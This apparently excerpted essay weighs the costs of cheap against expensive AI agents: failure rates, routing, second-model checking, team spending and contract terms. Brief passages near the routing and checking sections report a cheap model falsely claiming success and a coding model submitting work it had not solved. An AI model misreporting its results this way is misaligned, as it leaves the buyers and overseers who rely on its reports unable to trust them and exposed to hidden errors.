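The trial would probably favour the cheap agent for many tasks, because they are easy. Composio's *Fable 5 vs. GLM-5.2 on real-world agentic tasks* compared the two models on 47 jobs, such as removing duplicate customer records and repairing a recurring calendar event. Fable 5 completed all 47 and GLM-5.2 completed 45, so a company that gave these jobs to GLM-5.2 would have had only two failures to deal with. The test was small, however, and Composio sells tools for agents. By the audit rule, even 47 successes out of 47 are compatible with a failure rate of about 6%.

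Other outputs take seconds to check. ChatPRD describes using GLM 5.2 to redesign part of a web page. The first version had buttons that were too bright and too wide, which anyone could see at a glance, and one round of feedback mostly fixed the problem. Software tests can check some work without any human time. If a person can spot and fix a failure in 30 seconds, each failure costs 50 cents at $60 an hour, so a cheap agent can fail quite often before it loses its advantage.

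Prices for a given level of ability are also falling quickly. Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 comes close to Fable 5 at half the price, and that OpenAI cut its prices for developers by 20%. A buyer who can't justify the price of today's best model may be able to buy nearly the same reliability for much less within months.

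But falling prices also weaken the case for accepting more failures. If the expensive agent's price for a supplier report drops from $5 to $2.50 and the cheap agent still costs 50 cents, the saving from the cheap one falls from $4.50 to $2. The break-even cost of a failure then falls from $45 to $20, or from 45 to 20 minutes of the manager's time.

State of AI's *Tokens Got 75% Cheaper. Companies Blew Their AI Budgets Anyway* (2026) argues that switching to a cheaper model changes the price of each call but doesn't limit how many calls staff make, and that the number of calls caused the overspending. More calls also mean more output to check.

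### Routing

*Routing* means sending easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to a more expensive model or a person. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that companies were looking for tools to automate this. Mills (2026) argued in August that routing turns models into interchangeable commodities, in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*.

A simple router works in four steps:

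1. It estimates how hard a task is, from the request itself or from past tasks like it.
2. It sends the task to the cheap model unless the estimate is above some limit.
3. If the cheap model gets stuck or reports that it is unsure, the router passes the task to a better model.
4. If that model also fails, or a mistake would be very expensive, a person takes over.

A buyer can also route steps within a single task to different models. At every step, an agent rereads its instructions, the conversation so far and the latest results. According to data from the cost-tracking company Vantage, cited in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026), this input accounts for about 85% of a typical session's cost. Mane therefore recommends asking which model needs to process each step. For example, a cheap model could collect the four firms' price lists and a better one could compare them.

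#### What happened at Harvey

The best-known example of routing is Harvey, the legal AI company. According to 锦缎's account of the Journal's July report, Harvey gives routine tasks to GLM-5.2, along with a tool for judging whether a task is too hard. If it is, GLM hands it to Fable 5.

In June, Fireworks AI's *Matching frontier performance through training and harness engineering* reported a test of an earlier version of this idea, in which the better model gives advice instead of taking over. The test used 100 tasks from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. GLM 5.1 did the work and could ask Claude Opus 4.7 for help, which it did 0.83 times per task on average. A task counts as fully passed only if the output meets every criterion that experts wrote for it.

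| Setup | Tasks fully passed | Inference cost for 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 alone | 12 | $121 |
| GLM 5.1 with Opus 4.7 as adviser | 18 | $368 |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 14 | $954 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | $75 |
| Kimi K2.6 with extra training on legal tasks | 15 | $84 |

Fireworks AI sells access to the open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The cost difference is large enough to take seriously, but the quality difference, 18 tasks against 14, could easily be chance, because rerunning the same setup typically changes the score by about 2.5 tasks.

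All five setups also left a lawyer something to fix in at least 82 of 100 tasks. Using GLM with an adviser instead of Opus alone saves $5.86 a task, which pays for just under three minutes of a lawyer's time at $120 an hour. Nobody timed lawyers correcting the drafts, so it is unknown whether the GLM drafts take enough extra time to correct to cancel the saving.

GLM alone met 89.2% of the individual criteria and Opus met 91.1%. The full benchmark has about 60 criteria per task, so GLM would miss roughly one more per task than Opus. GLM also costs $8.33 less per task, enough to pay for about four minutes of the lawyer's time. By this rough estimate, GLM alone is the better buy only if the lawyer can find and fix the extra omission in about four minutes. That seems possible for a missing date but probably not for a missed legal risk.

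Newer models have reduced this work but not eliminated it. In July, Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 met 93.6% of criteria and GLM-5.2 met 91.0%, but even Fable, the leader, fully passed only 14.2% of tasks. In later results from Vals AI, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of criteria and fully passed 27.1% of tasks. Harvey has since trained its own version of an open-weight model, Kimi K3, and says this nearly doubled the number of tasks the model fully passed. That would cut supervision as well as the AI bill.

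#### What routing costs when it misses

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, give a formula for the expected cost of a process in which an agent makes some decisions and passes others to a person. In words, it is:

expected cost = (all decisions × cost of an automatic decision) + (decisions passed to a person × extra cost of a person) + (wrong automatic decisions × penalty for an error)

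Suppose a purchase takes six decisions. The agent makes five of them at 10 cents each and passes the sixth to a person, which costs $3. If 1% of the agent's decisions are wrong and each error costs $100, the expected cost per purchase is $0.50 + $3.00 + $5.00, or $8.50. Switching to a model that costs half as much would save 25 cents, but a rise in the error rate from 1% to 1.05% would cancel that saving.

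Pal and Bhattacharya tested their method on a multinational company's records of 251,734 purchases. Their rule passes a decision to a person if the situation is rare in past records, people have often handled it differently, or a lot of money is at stake. They used a simulated agent that always chose the most common next step, not an AI model. The method predicted the agent's accuracy to within 3.4 percentage points on average. That is impressive, but in the example above, an error of that size would change the cost of a purchase by $17, twice the original total.

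The hard cases a router misses can cost more than the router saves. In the supplier report example, suppose 20 of the 100 reports are hard and the cheap agent does the other 80 as well as the expensive one. A router that sorts every report correctly saves $360 a year. Suppose instead that the router mistakes five hard reports for easy ones, and the cheap agent fails on three that the expensive agent would have got right. The saving on inference rises to $382.50 because the cheap agent does more of the work. But the three failures cost $324, at the average of $108 each from the earlier calculation, which reduces the net saving to $58.50.

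Even that may be too optimistic, because a report that the router rates as easy may also look fine to the manager. If the manager misses all three failures, finance spends 15 hours on cleanup, which costs $900, and the company loses about $520.

Harvey's setup relies on the cheap model to recognise when a task is too hard for it. Not every cheap model can do this. In tests by Bouzenia and colleagues, for example, GPT-5-nano falsely reported success.

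A company can also underestimate a cheap agent's failure rate if it uses the same trials to choose the agent's tasks and to measure how often it fails. In Lijo's example, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on every type of task. The company tries each type ten times and labels it reliable if at least nine attempts succeed. About 38% of the types pass by luck alone, with a measured success rate of 93%. If the company gives those tasks to the agent, it will get nearly three times as many failures as it expects. It can avoid this by using half of the attempts to choose the tasks and the other half to measure the failure rate.

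### Checking by a second model

A company can also have a second model check the first one's work before a person sees it. If an AI check costs $1 per report, checking a hundred supplier reports costs $100. An average failure costs $108, so the checking pays for itself if it prevents one failure in those hundred reports.

Having a better model check a cheaper one's work can be a worse choice than using the better model alone. In Lijo's test, having Sonnet check Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much as using Sonnet alone, and each brief took more than three times as long. Sonnet looked up every figure in every draft, so checking the work took at least as much effort as doing it. The checking was also unnecessary, because all 140 of Haiku's drafts were correct. Given the costs Lijo assumed, about 67 audits that found no errors would have justified skipping the review.

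A less thorough check would be cheaper but would miss more. Lijo's reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors when it could look up one line, 48% with three lines and all of them with nine. With between one and nine lookups, it caught 89% of the figures that came from the wrong company, but only 44% to 67% of each of the other kinds of error.

#### Shared blind spots

The second model's value depends on whether it catches errors that the manager would miss. The cheap agent gets 15 reports in a hundred wrong, and the manager alone catches 12. Suppose the second model also catches and fixes 12 of the 15. If it misses three at random, the manager will probably catch at least two of them, and on average fewer than one bad report in a hundred will reach the finance department. If it misses the same three as the manager, all three get through. The manager then has no corrections to make, but the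 company still pays $900 for cleanup.

Two models can agree and both be wrong. Jarmak gives an example in which two AI graders each judge 100 outputs. They both pass 85, both fail 5 and disagree about the other 10, so they agree 90% of the time. But each grader passes 90% of the outputs, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Two graders that passed everything would agree 100% of the time without catching any errors.

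A buyer can test which errors the checker misses by giving it old outputs whose errors staff discovered only after using them. These are a better test than planted errors, which Lijo warns can make a checker look better than it is. If the checker misses most of the errors that staff missed, it will save some corrections but little of the cleanup that follows when staff use a faulty output.

Where possible, the buyer should check the agent's work by running it instead of asking a model for its opinion. In one set of tests that Jarmak describes, a coding model submitted work in every trial but solved only 44% of the tasks, according to an independent check.

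### How a mixed team should spend its money

*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents* (Herbold, 2026) used a simulation to look for the cheapest mix of developers and agents. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in March 2026 that he would be alarmed if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Herbold wanted to know whether any rule tying token spending to salary makes sense.

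In the simulation, agents can take eight roles, including writing features, fixing bugs, reviewing code and writing tests. Five need human supervision, and each agent in those roles takes up some of the developers' time every week. Developers then review design proposals and help agents that get stuck, and they spend only the remaining time on their own coding. Any bug not fixed by the release date escapes to users. The total cost is the sum of salaries, tokens and the cost of escaped bugs.

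Herbold searched for the cheapest team in 432 scenarios that varied in the agents' ability and price, project speed and the cost of bugs. Escaped bugs cost more than anything else, and the cheapest teams spent 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs. The agents' ability mattered more than their token price. Teams with highly capable agents were usually cheaper than teams of people alone, but weak agents gave no consistent advantage. No single token budget per developer was right for every scenario, and except on very fast projects, the cheapest teams spent more on developers than on agents.

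This supports paying for reliability, but some of the result comes from Herbold's assumption that better agents create fewer bugs and need less supervision. The simulation therefore shows how much those differences would be worth, not how large they are.

Herbold's simulation may also overstate how well automated checking works. It gives tests, code review and security audits independent chances to catch each bug, so a bug that gets past one is no more likely to get past the next. If real checks tend to miss the same bugs, spending more on them will catch fewer bugs than it does in the simulation, and agents that make fewer mistakes will be worth more.

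### Making the seller pay for failures

A contract can shift some of the cost of failures to the seller. The simplest terms are a refund for each failed task or a charge only for accepted results, such as Intercom's charge per resolved case. Either one returns very little money. The cheap agent fails on 15 of every 100 supplier reports, so at 50 cents a report the company would get back $7.50, while the failures cost it $1,620 in staff time.

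The seller would have to pay about $42 for each failure, or 84 times the price of a report, to leave the company no worse off than with the expensive agent. It would owe $630 on sales of $50. A seller that agreed to this would have to raise its price by $6.30, from $0.50 to $6.80 a report, which is more than the expensive agent costs. The contract can't reduce the cost of failures, but asking for this term could be a useful test, because a seller with a low failure rate can offer it for a small extra charge. A seller that refuses may know something about its agent that the buyer doesn't.

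Other terms cost the seller less. A buyer can ask for notice before the seller changes the model, so staff know when to check more carefully. It can also ask for the right to end the contract without penalty if the agent fails a repeat of the trial, and for records of what the agent did, which make it easier to trace an error to its source.

Compensation for staff time is harder to enforce. The two sides have to agree on what counts as a failure, and the seller can argue that the manager's instructions were unclear. The buyer also needs records of the hours it lost, which few companies keep. Errors that nobody notices never lead to a claim. Software contracts also often cap the seller's liability at roughly what the buyer has paid, which is a small amount for a cheap agent.

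A contract with the seller also doesn't bind the people an error harms. Pal and Bhattacharya cite the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers. The airline, not the chatbot, was liable for the mistake. A company might recover some of its losses from its supplier, but it has to deal with the customer first. If it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, as many buyers of cheap models do, there may be no supplier to claim from.
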